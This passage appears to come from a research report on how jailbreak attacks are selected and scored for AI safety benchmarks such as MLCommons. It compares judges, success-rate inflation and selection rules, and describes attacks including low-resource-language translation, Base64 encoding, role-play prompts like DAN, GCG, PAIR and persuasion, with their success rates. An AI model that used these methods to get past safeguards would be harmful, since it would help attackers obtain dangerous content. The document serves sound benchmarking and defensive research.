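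In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger version of the experiment from 2021. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions and randomly split each paper's reviewers between the two copies. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment, and each paper's authors answered the two sets of reviews separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
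|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The disagreement rate was only 23% mainly because both committees rejected most papers. Different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance still carries some information. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49.4% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 14.9% for a paper that the first had rejected.

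Choosing only the most honoured papers would make the selection more arbitrary. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but they agreed on only three.

Much of the disagreement was probably about how interesting or important a paper was, which matters little to a benchmark. The organisers accepted any paper that either committee wanted, unless they found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for such flaws, though one committee had recommended each of them. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, since two committees can overlook the same mistake. The experiments covered all kinds of machine-learning papers, so reviewers may be more or less consistent about jailbreak papers.

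### Reviewers seldom run the attack

In 2021, NeurIPS asked its reviewers to read, evaluate and discuss papers with one another. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers shared 9,122 submissions, nearly all of which got at least three reviews. Reviewers therefore averaged over three papers each in about two months, which leaves little time for rerunning experiments. Even a reviewer who tried would be unable to rerun the experiments in many jailbreak papers, because the prompts and code are missing, as Chao and colleagues found.

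A reviewer can still check whether the experiment, as described, supports the reported success rate. On average, published rates can be reproduced under the original conditions. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks and tested them under those conditions, the attacks scored an average of 0.26 points higher than originally reported.

A repeatable success rate can still be misleading if the judge counts useless replies as successes. Maple and colleagues say they could not match some published rates partly because definitions of success differed.

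### One attack, three success rates

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how far the judge can change the result. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and applied three judges:

- Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A trained classifier scores how risky a reply is.
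- A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows a written rubric that asks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

The table averages their results over the three models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
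| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Average | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first under keyword matching but last under the rubric, while persuasion rises from seventh to first. The classifier scores DeepInception lower than the rubric does and translation much higher, so no fixed correction could convert one column into another. A benchmark builder who picked the top three attacks by keyword matching would miss all of the rubric's top three.

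However, the rubric's ranking isn't the true one. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate that judge, and two of the attacks, PAIR and persuasion, also used Qwen3-30B to build or select their prompts. Persuasion may therefore have gained an advantage by producing replies that its helper model rates highly. The attacks also had different numbers of attempts, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance.

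The number of attempts is something a careful reviewer can catch without running anything. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − 0.99^K

With 90 attempts, the success rate rises to about 60%, although the attack is no better than before. In a follow-up on the model Vicuna, repeated rewriting led DeepInception by 64% to 32% under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five attempts instead of one and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. A paper could therefore make its new attack look better than an old one by giving the new attack more attempts.

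Repeated attempts can succeed even without an attack. When the team sent each unchanged request 100 times to Llama 2, every request succeeded at least once under keyword matching, and half did under the rubric. Any claim based on many attempts therefore needs a baseline with the same number of attempts.

### Claims of 90% and scores of 30%

Published studies often use the weak kind of judge. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers that were highly cited or had appeared at leading venues. Among the attacks it lists with a venue, at least 13 were judged partly or wholly by refusal keywords, although only two relied on keywords alone. The listing is somewhat loose, since the reference list cites four of the 13 only as preprints, which are released without review.

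Huang and colleagues then tested ten attacks with a stricter method. For each of 200 harmful questions, they wrote a short list of items that a useful answer must contain, such as a necessary tool or step. A judge checked which items appeared in the reply, and the score was the share present. Some of these attacks had reported success rates above 90%, but the best average score in the new test was about 30%.

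The new score gives partial credit, so a reply with two of four items earns 50%. An attack that drew half an answer to every question would score 50% here, but a yes-or-no judge could score it anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the judge's threshold for success. The models and questions were different too, so the original papers did not necessarily overstate success threefold.

A fairer comparison applies several judges to the same replies. Huang and colleagues collected replies that had failed in recognisable ways, such as repeating the question or producing gibberish, and counted how often each judge wrongly labelled them as successes. Keyword matching mislabelled 74% of the garbled replies and 88% of those that only rephrased the question, compared with 4% and 5% for their own method.

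The test somewhat favours their method, because they defined some of the failures by the absence of the kinds of detail the method checks for, though gibberish is a failure on any definition. Two human experts also labelled 700 replies. One agreed with the language model used for scoring on 95% of them, and the other on 97%.

Judges can also underestimate an attack's success. PAIR often produces replies with safety disclaimers or an educational tone, and Huang and colleagues found that earlier language-model judges sometimes misclassified these as harmless. Reviewers could therefore reject a good attack because its authors used a poor judge.

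Their results also allow a rough test of whether accepted attacks work better than unreviewed ones. Four of the ten attacks need access to a model's internals, so the team ran those four only on two Llama models. The table compares all ten attacks on those two models.

| Attack | Venue listed in the survey | Average score on the two Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | ICLR | 29.5% |
| SCAV | NeurIPS | 26.2% |
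| GPTFuzzer | USENIX Security | 20.3% |
| PAIR | SaTML | 14.5% |
| DeepInception | None | 9.9% |
| GCG | None | 8.6% |
| TAP | NeurIPS | 4.3% |
| DRA | USENIX Security | 4.0% |
| MultiJail | ICLR | 3.6% |
| FSJ | NeurIPS | 0.4% |

The two attacks not accepted at a peer-reviewed venue scored higher than four of the eight that were. Ten attacks are too few to show that acceptance is uninformative, and a score near zero may reflect a poor implementation. Still, scores vary so widely among the accepted attacks that acceptance alone does little to predict how well any one of them will work.

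### A historical case: translation into Scots Gaelic

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach claimed that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. They illustrated this with the opening of a reply that appeared to give dangerous instructions.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The model stopped refusing, but its replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. When the researchers read full replies to the same kind of request, instead of only the opening, they found no usable information.

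To find out whether other jailbreaks have this problem, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments with 37 of them. In the first, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests and sent these to Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed. Since Dolphin answers such requests anyway, any drop in the quality of its answers must come from the jailbreak. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent these to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

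A judge that checks only for refusals will miss this loss of quality. Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies, then compared several automated judges with the median human rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Their own rubric scored replies only 0.01 too high, with a correlation of 0.85. The sample contained many failed jailbreaks, and one with more real successes would have left keyword matching less room to overstate scores.

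The 2026 results for translation have a similar explanation. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final replies to the translated requests and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Vicuna apparently treated translation as the task. None of those replies helped an attacker, but keyword matching counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

The Scots Gaelic paper is a limited test of peer review because later studies cite it as a preprint. MultiJail, which also translates requests into languages with little training data, is a better test because Huang and colleagues list it as an ICLR paper. It averaged 2.6% across the five models in their test, partly because the replies often strayed from the original question. The MultiJail paper had used a language model as its judge, so avoiding keyword matching doesn't guarantee a reliable result.

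Translation may still be harmful today despite these results. GPT-4 in 2023 and the small models in the later tests may have failed because they knew the languages poorly. A current model that is fluent in Scots Gaelic could give a complete answer if its safeguards missed the request. A benchmark should therefore keep translation among its candidates, test it on capable models and judge the full reply.

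### What artifact badges certify

Some conferences arrange for reviewers to run the code. USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS, three leading academic security conferences, offer artifact evaluation for the code and data behind accepted papers. A separate committee tries to install and run the material, then awards badges. The names vary by venue, but the badges generally certify three things.

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open for a jailbreak |
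|---|---|---|
| Available | The material is in a lasting public archive | Whether the code runs |
| Functional | The material is documented, complete and runs as described | Whether it produces the published success rate |
| Reproduced | The committee obtained the paper's main results with the authors' material | Whether the judge counted the right replies as successes |

A "reproduced" badge is much better evidence than acceptance alone, because someone outside the team has run the attack. But the committee normally uses the paper's judge as well as its code. If a paper used keyword matching and reported a 96% success rate for a translation attack, a competent committee would get about the same figure and could award the badge. Rejudging a sample of the saved replies with a better judge would catch errors in the keyword matching and would take little extra work.

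A missing badge is weak evidence against an attack. The evaluation has often been optional, a commercial model may have changed since the experiment, and a search may be too expensive for a volunteer committee to repeat. Many jailbreak papers never have the option of an evaluation. Only five of the attacks in Huang's survey are listed at these three conferences, and most of the others with a venue appeared at machine-learning or language-processing conferences. In 2021, NeurIPS relied on a checklist of reproducibility questions for authors, and a completed checklist doesn't show that anyone has run the code.

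### Attacks that never reach a venue

Even perfect reviewers can assess only the attacks that someone submits. Conferences look for new and interesting work, so researchers have little reason to write up a simple role-play prompt that thousands of people already know. Peer review will therefore tend to miss the most ordinary attacks in real use. It is a better filter for a benchmark meant to represent published research, but it can still exclude even the most prominent attacks. GCG, the most-mentioned attack in the literature, had 1,837 citations when Huang and colleagues surveyed the field, and they listed it only as a preprint.

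Forum users invented and spread DAN, but Shen's study of it appeared at ACM CCS. DAN would therefore fail a rule that the attack's own proposal must have passed review, but pass one that accepts a reviewed study testing the attack. GCG also passes the second rule, because Huang and colleagues tested it in a paper that ICLR published in 2026. The second rule is better for a benchmark because it allows for attacks without academic inventors and requires a test by someone who has less reason than the inventor to exaggerate the result.

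Either rule causes a delay. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months from the submission deadline to a decision. If a sound paper has an even chance of acceptance at each conference, it needs two attempts on average, or about eight months of review, plus any wait between deadlines. PAIR circulated as a preprint in 2023, but the venue listed for it in Huang's survey is a 2025 conference. By then, the models it was designed to attack were out of date.

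MLCommons avoids much of this delay because it does not require peer review. In the February 2026 methodology paper, Maple and colleagues date each attack from its first public appearance and record any later conference separately. Their fast track for high-profile attacks does not require publication; press coverage, practitioner uptake or interest from standards bodies is enough. Uptake can mean appearing in vendors' security advisories, red-team disclosures or major open-source repositories.

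The rule lets in attacks that would be peer-reviewed late or never, but none of its three signals shows that an attack works. A newspaper may report a dramatic screenshot, and a preprint may print only the start of a promising reply. The signals are good reasons to test an attack quickly, but a benchmark should include it only after someone has run it and read the full responses.

### What review still adds

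Peer review improves the evidence about an attack in ways that a forum post rarely matches. Reviewers can insist that authors state a threat model, including whether the attacker can see the model's internals and how many attempts are allowed. They can also ask for a comparison with existing attacks. The published paper is a dated record with named authors, and NeurIPS also publishes the reviews of accepted papers. This record helps auditors understand why a benchmark includes an attack and gives later researchers a specific claim to test.

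The demand for comparisons can also preserve bad methods. Most papers in Huang's survey used the same old set of harmful requests, and keyword matching was the most common way to judge the replies. Huang and colleagues suspect that new studies copy this setup so that their results can be compared with earlier ones. A reviewer who asks for the standard comparison may therefore be asking for another unreliable success rate. Authors can report a better measure alongside the old one.

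Benchmark builders can also check most of these qualities themselves. To prioritize sources for their taxonomy, Maple and colleagues looked for a clear threat model, tests on safety-trained models, reproducible artifacts and quantitative evidence of success. They did not include acceptance at a venue among these criteria. Builders can apply the same checks to preprints and practitioners' reports, and should do so for accepted papers too. If a paper gives only a success rate, they should ask for the judge's instructions, the number of attempts and a sample of complete replies before relying on it.

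## Applying the criteria together

Many attacks meet one criterion but not another. GCG, for example, is prominent and has public code but no listed publication venue. A benchmark team therefore needs a rule for combining the criteria, and the choice of rule can determine which model looks safer.

### Two studies with "representative" attacks

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 200 known attacks and tested 17 of them on nine models, using 160 questions that AI companies' usage policies forbid. To qualify, an attack needed a public code repository and either a paper at a leading venue or a high citation count. In December 2024, the chosen attacks had between 20 and 916 citations, with an average of about 255.

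This rule considers prevalence, released code and peer review, although citation counts are a better measure of how much attention an attack has received than of whether others have rerun it successfully. The rule sets no minimum number of citations, so outsiders can't tell which attacks narrowly missed inclusion.

The team selected four of the 17 attacks in another way. Three are prompts written by JailbreakChat users, chosen because they had the most votes on the site. The fourth, MasterKey, had no available code, so the team approximated it by using material from MasterKey's paper to rewrite AIM, one of the three JailbreakChat prompts. The rewritten version's success rate was within 12 points of AIM's on all nine models. The two therefore behave almost like one attack, which gets double weight in an average over all 17.

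Meeting the criteria also didn't guarantee that an attack worked. With no attack, the models answered 42% of the questions on average, partly because models freely discuss some of the forbidden topics, such as political campaigning. Four of the 17 attacks did worse than sending the plain question. Three of these used encoding or translation, which some of the models probably couldn't follow.

The other study is a survey that introduces Security Cube, a framework for evaluating attacks, defences and judges. The survey shares the short title *SoK* (2026) with the unrelated PIAtlas paper. It tests 13 attacks, with the stated aim of covering every category in its own classification, which sorts 34 known attacks into seven types.

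| Type of attack | Attacks listed | With public code |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's internal signals | 9 | 8 |
| Human-designed strategies, such as persuasion | 8 | 7 |
| Prompts written by another language model | 6 | 4 |
| Conversations over several turns | 5 | 3 |
| Weaknesses of particular models, such as poor handling of ciphers | 3 | 3 |
| Small edits to the text | 2 | 2 |
| Automatic variations on a template | 1 | 1 |
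| Total | 34 | 28 |

A coverage rule gives every type of attack a place but doesn't determine which attack fills it. One attack per type fills seven of the 13 places, so the other six must be filled on other grounds. The rule also favours attacks whose type has few other examples on the list. GPTFuzzer is the only template attack listed, so it would get a place however weak it was, while there are nine candidates for the guided search place.

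Classifications differ in which attacks they group together. Chu and colleagues put GPTFuzzer in the same category as AutoDAN, while the Security Cube classification groups AutoDAN with GCG. Only eight of the 17 attacks in *JailbreakRadar* appear among the 34. Both sets of attacks can still be called representative, because one study sampled well-known attacks with code and the other sampled types of attack.

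### From literature search to reported score

MLCommons combines the two approaches, using coverage to decide which categories need an attack and evidence to decide which attacks to consider. In the February 2026 methodology paper, Maple and colleagues adapted PRISMA, a procedure that medical researchers use to make literature reviews repeatable. They searched Google Scholar, two publishers' libraries, a preprint server and curated lists on GitHub. Each query combined one term each for the model, the attack, and safety or security. They then removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full.

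The team kept only English-language sources that described a prompt-based attack in enough detail to place it in the taxonomy. It excluded attacks that need several turns or don't transfer to modern models.

The last exclusion keeps obsolete attacks from diluting the score, but it could also remove attacks that would work on more capable models. Keeping an attack that fails because developers have fixed the weakness is useful too, since it would show whether the weakness returns in a later model.

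Among the sources that passed these tests, the team prioritised those with quality signals such as a clear threat model, which it used in place of venue acceptance. None of these signals is compulsory, so released code counts in an attack's favour but is not required. Prevalence matters mainly for mechanisms, and the taxonomy shows each mechanism's share of the evidence.

Only the first of the three tiers of mechanisms is used for the reported results, while Tiers 2 and 3 support wider research and future expansion. Maple and colleagues describe Tier 1 as an attempt to balance breadth across the families with high-quality implementation. These aims can conflict, because the best-documented attack in a neglected family may be less well documented than five role-play attacks.

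For v1.0, Maple and colleagues decided to include at least one leaf from each of the eight categories. Eight attacks would have met that minimum, but the benchmark implemented twelve. The extra four affect the score as well as the coverage, because each attack supplies a roughly equal share of the responses. A category with two attacks therefore has about twice the influence on the score as a category with one.

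The attacks MLCommons ran met the benchmark's minimum, but the reported results fell short of it because MLCommons dropped the content framing attack, leaving eleven attacks in seven categories. In effect, MLCommons also required that the judge be able to score the responses, a criterion missing from its selection rules.

The judge's reliability is also uncertain for at least one of the attacks that stayed in the benchmark. MLCommons validated the judge on 859 human-labelled responses from ten attacks, and added two more attacks after finalizing that set. It later dropped one attack, which may have been one of those two, so the reported results include one or two attacks on which nobody had compared the judge with human labels.

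### The risks of choosing the strongest settings

After selecting an attack, MLCommons tried different configurations on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B and kept the settings that worked best.

With about 15 development prompts, each configuration had about 45 responses, which is few enough for luck to decide the winner. Suppose nine configurations all have a true success rate of 30%. The standard error of each measured rate is

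√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 45) = 6.8 points

and the best of the nine will show a rate of about 40% on average, although it is no better than the others. The calculation treats all 45 responses as independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the real error is probably larger. The inflated figure doesn't enter the benchmark's results, because MLCommons kept the development prompts out of the main test. But the team could easily choose an ordinary configuration in the belief that it was the strongest.

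When a team averages results over several development models, the weakest model can also largely determine which attack it chooses. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasion ranked first under the rubric largely because it succeeded on all 50 requests against Vicuna. On the other two models it averaged 29%, while DeepInception averaged 40%. A team that wanted one attack would therefore choose differently depending on whether its development models included Vicuna. The team could detect this problem by looking at each model's results separately.

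Qwen2.5-7B posed a different problem because it was also on the test panel. MLCommons normally keeps models off that panel if they helped create or tune the attacks.

MLCommons's estimate of how much this hurt the model's score covers only the attack that used Qwen to write prompts. If that attack is one of eleven with equal shares, and the model's overall rate of harmful responses is R, then removing the attack lowers the rate by at most

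(1 − R) ÷ 10

The maximum applies if the attack succeeded every time. If R is 30%, for example, the rate could fall by at most 7 points. But Qwen also helped choose the settings for the other attacks, and removing one attack doesn't undo that. To measure the full effect, MLCommons would have to choose the settings again without Qwen and rerun the benchmark. For the next version, it plans to check the test panel against a list of models that generated attacks or served as judges. The list should also include the models used to compare configurations.

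Finally, the strongest attack on a model without defences may be useless against a product with filters. In *JailbreakRadar*, LAA, which adds a string of characters found by search to a fixed template, had the highest average success rate of the 17 attacks, at 87%. With eight defences running together, its rate fell to zero. DrAttack, which splits a request into fragments and replaces some of the words, became the most successful attack, though its rate fell from 63% to 36%.

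The defences also stopped the other attacks that start from well-known human-written prompts, probably because such prompts resemble one another and are easy to detect. MLCommons expects to test systems with such safeguards in future, so it should choose the attack settings for those tests on similarly protected systems.

### Why three criteria are not three independent votes

Released code makes an attack easier to rerun, and acceptance of its paper brings it to the attention of more people who might rerun it. Both therefore raise the number of reruns, which is used to measure prevalence. Because the three criteria are not independent, giving an attack one point for each criterion it meets would partly count the same information twice.

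Releasing code can greatly increase how often an attack is rerun. Suppose two attacks work equally well, but only one has public code. Ten research groups each have a 40% chance of rerunning the attack with code and a 10% chance of rerunning the other. The chance of at least three reruns is then 83% for the attack with code and 7% for the one without. If half of all attacks have code, about 92% of attacks with at least three reruns will have it. In that case, a benchmark builder who knows that an attack is common learns almost nothing from finding that it has public code.

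These probabilities are invented, but the literature shows a similar pattern. Of the 34 attacks listed in the Security Cube study, 28 (82%) have public code, compared with 44% of the non-benchmark papers in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. The comparison is rough because those papers cover a wider range of topics, but we would expect such a gap if attacks with code were more likely to become well known, or if survey writers preferred to list them.

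An attack can also meet several criteria for the same reason. A simple template is easy for its creators to release, for reviewers to understand and for other teams to run, so its simplicity can help it meet all three criteria. A well-known research group may find it easier to interest both reviewers and other researchers. Once a benchmark includes an attack, that use adds to the attack's prevalence count, which makes the next benchmark more likely to include it.

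Shared software also strengthens the link. Fang and colleagues report that Jailbreak Foundry reuses an average of 82.5% of the code for each attack. Running another attack therefore takes much less work, and comparisons are fairer when attacks use the same surrounding code. But a fault in the shared code could affect many attacks, and reruns by several teams wouldn't expose it if they all used the framework.

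Each criterion is still useful because it can reveal a defect that the others miss. But it is a mistake to count passing all three as three separate confirmations that the attack works.

A benchmark builder can judge each piece of evidence in light of the others. Three successful reruns of an attack without public code are stronger evidence than three of an attack with it, because each team had to write its own version. Some suspicion is reasonable if nobody has rerun an attack whose code has been public for two years, but not if the code was released last month. Counting attempts as well as successes also helps, because four successes in four attempts are better evidence than five in fifteen.

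### Eight attacks under three selection rules

The rule for combining the criteria can matter a lot. In an invented example, a team has eight candidate attacks from the four families in the MLCommons taxonomy. An attack meets the prevalence criterion if at least three independent groups have used it successfully.

| Attack | Family | Independent groups | Public code | Accepted at a venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
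| A | Overt carrier | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Overt carrier | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Overt carrier | 5 | Yes | No |
| D | Perturbation | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| E | Perturbation | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| F | Encoding | 3 | Yes | No |
| G | Composition | 2 | No | Yes |
| H | Encoding | 1 | No | No |

The team wants to compare two AI systems. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all attacks in a family produce the same share of harmful responses.

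| Family | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt carrier | 36% | 10% |
| Perturbation | 13% | 20% |
| Encoding | 12% | 30% |
| Composition | 30% | 50% |

A strict team requires all three criteria and selects A, B and D. A lenient team requires at least two and selects A to F. A team that wants to cover every attack family takes the attack with the most independent groups in each, which gives A, D, F and G. Each team then averages the results for its attacks.

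| Selection rule | Attacks | System 1 | System 2 | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | A, B, D | 28.3% | 13.3% | System 2 |
| Any two criteria | A to F | 24.3% | 16.7% | System 2 |
| Best in each family | A, D, F, G | 22.8% | 27.5% | System 1 |

The strict team finds that System 1 gives harmful responses more than twice as often as System 2, while the team that wants coverage finds that System 2 gives them more often. All three teams ran genuine attacks, judged them correctly and had a defensible reason for including each attack.

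The lenient rule and the coverage rule resemble those in the two published studies. *JailbreakRadar* requires public code, plus either a high citation count or publication at a venue. If use by three groups is treated as equivalent to a high citation count, this rule also selects A to F. A rule based on covering every category, as in the Security Cube study, selects A, D, F and G.

More seed prompts wouldn't resolve the disagreement. With 264 seeds per attack and independent responses, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the systems is about 4 points under both rules. The difference is 15.0 points under the strict rule and 4.8 under the coverage rule, so the two benchmarks would have different winners, each statistically clear.

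The reversal comes from which attacks each rule selects and how much weight each family gets. Three of the six attacks selected by the lenient rule are overt carriers, the only family in which System 2 does better. If the lenient team kept the same six attacks but gave the three families equal weight, the systems would be almost level, at 20.3% and 20.0%. The coverage rule also adds G, which puts System 1 ahead by 4.8 points.

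Dropping G would therefore turn a clear result into a tie. MLCommons lost its only attack in one category this way, although we cannot know whether that changed any comparison between its models.

It is also possible to calculate how many carriers it takes to change the winner. System 1's rate is 26 points higher than System 2's on carriers and an average of 15 points lower on the other three families. If carriers have a share w of the total weight and the other families divide the rest equally, the systems tie when

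26w = 15(1 − w)

which gives w = 37%. Carriers have 67% of the weight under the strict rule, 50% under the lenient one and 25% under the coverage rule. Running every candidate wouldn't avoid the issue either. With all eight attacks weighted equally, carriers have 37.5% of the weight, and System 2 comes out slightly ahead, at 22.5% to 23.5%.

Which system is safer depends on the target population. System 2 is safer for ordinary use if 80% of real attempts use overt carriers, but System 1 is safer if the benchmark should represent each mechanism equally. The strongest attack in the set also succeeds less often against System 1 (36%) than against System 2 (50%), though a determined attacker might find a better one. The three selection rules don't determine which of these questions the team should ask.

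### A reversal in published results

Chu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show a similar reversal. The table shows the average success rate for two of their six categories and for all twelve attacks they ran on both models.

| Attacks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three human-written prompts | 75% | 40% |
| Four obfuscation attacks | 51% | 70% |
| All twelve | 71% | 60% |

GPT-4 would look much safer in a benchmark that chose attacks by votes on JailbreakChat, and less safe in one made up of obfuscation attacks. Nearly all of the difference in the second row comes from two attacks that use Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, numbers and symbols. GPT-4 answered more of these requests, apparently because it was better at decoding them. On the other two obfuscation attacks, the models were within 3 points of each other.

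The overall result is less fragile than the one in the invented example. The twelve attacks fall into five categories, and GPT-4 stays ahead, at 59% to 76%, when the categories have equal weight. A reader who knows this, and not only the 71% and 60%, can be more confident that GPT-4 was safer against this collection of attacks and can still see that it had a particular weakness.

### What a benchmark should record

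Readers need enough information to tell whether a ranking is robust or depends on the selection rule. Before testing any models, the team should record the target population and how it will weight the attacks. Otherwise it could try several defensible rules and publish the one that gives the most convenient result. Even an honest team may be most persuaded by the rule that confirms its expectations.

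MLCommons already uses a similar procedure to choose models. It ranked eligible open-weight models by downloads over the previous month and took the highest-ranked, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Popularity is a debatable basis for choosing models, but an outsider with the same download figures could repeat the selection and find any departures from the rule, and a rule for choosing attacks should be equally easy to check.

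Each attack then needs an entry that keeps the different kinds of evidence apart. A simple "yes" under each criterion hides too much. The entry for attack F, for instance, could include:

- the number of groups that tried it, how many succeeded, and whether any of them shared authors, code or prompts
- whether the team ran the released code, regenerated the prompts or wrote its own version, and how close it came to the published success rate
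- any peer review the attack has had, and whether anyone outside the original team has read full responses
- the date it first became public
- the models, prompts and judge used to choose its settings

The record should also cover attacks that narrowly failed the rule. Under the strict rule, C, E and F each miss one criterion. G misses two, but it needs only one more group to meet the prevalence criterion. The table shows what would happen if the strict team added one of these attacks to A, B and D.

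| Attack added | What it lacks | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| C | Venue | 30.3% | 12.5% |
| E | Two more groups | 24.5% | 15.0% |
| F | Venue | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| G | One more group, and code | 28.8% | 22.5% |

The coverage rule shows that the ranking isn't secure, even though System 2 stays ahead in every row. A team that checked only its near misses might not notice this, so it should also report the results under at least one rule that reflects a different target population. Changing the threshold from three groups to four is too small a variation to be informative, because under the lenient rule it would remove only F and leave System 2 well ahead.

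The easiest alternative is to reweight the results the team already has, for example by giving every category equal weight. This requires no new tests, and in the invented example it nearly eliminates the lenient team's 7.7-point difference. But reweighting provides no information about a family with no attacks. To learn about composition attacks, the team would have to implement G without its creators' code. AI agents have made this much easier, but the result would need careful checking. If the team decides not to implement G, the report should name the missing family next to the overall score.

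When two reasonable rules give opposite rankings, the team should report that the ranking depends on the kind of attack, rather than average the two rankings or pick the more cautious one. It should also publish the results by attack family, as far as the sample size and the judge's accuracy allow.

Most of this is compatible with keeping the attacks secret. The table above identifies each of the eight attacks only by a letter, and a real benchmark could publish a similar table. Exact counts might reveal a famous attack such as GCG, so the team could use ranges like "three to five groups". Authorised reviewers could compare the public table with the full records. MLCommons already keeps most of these records, so it would mainly need to add the candidates it rejected and its reasons.
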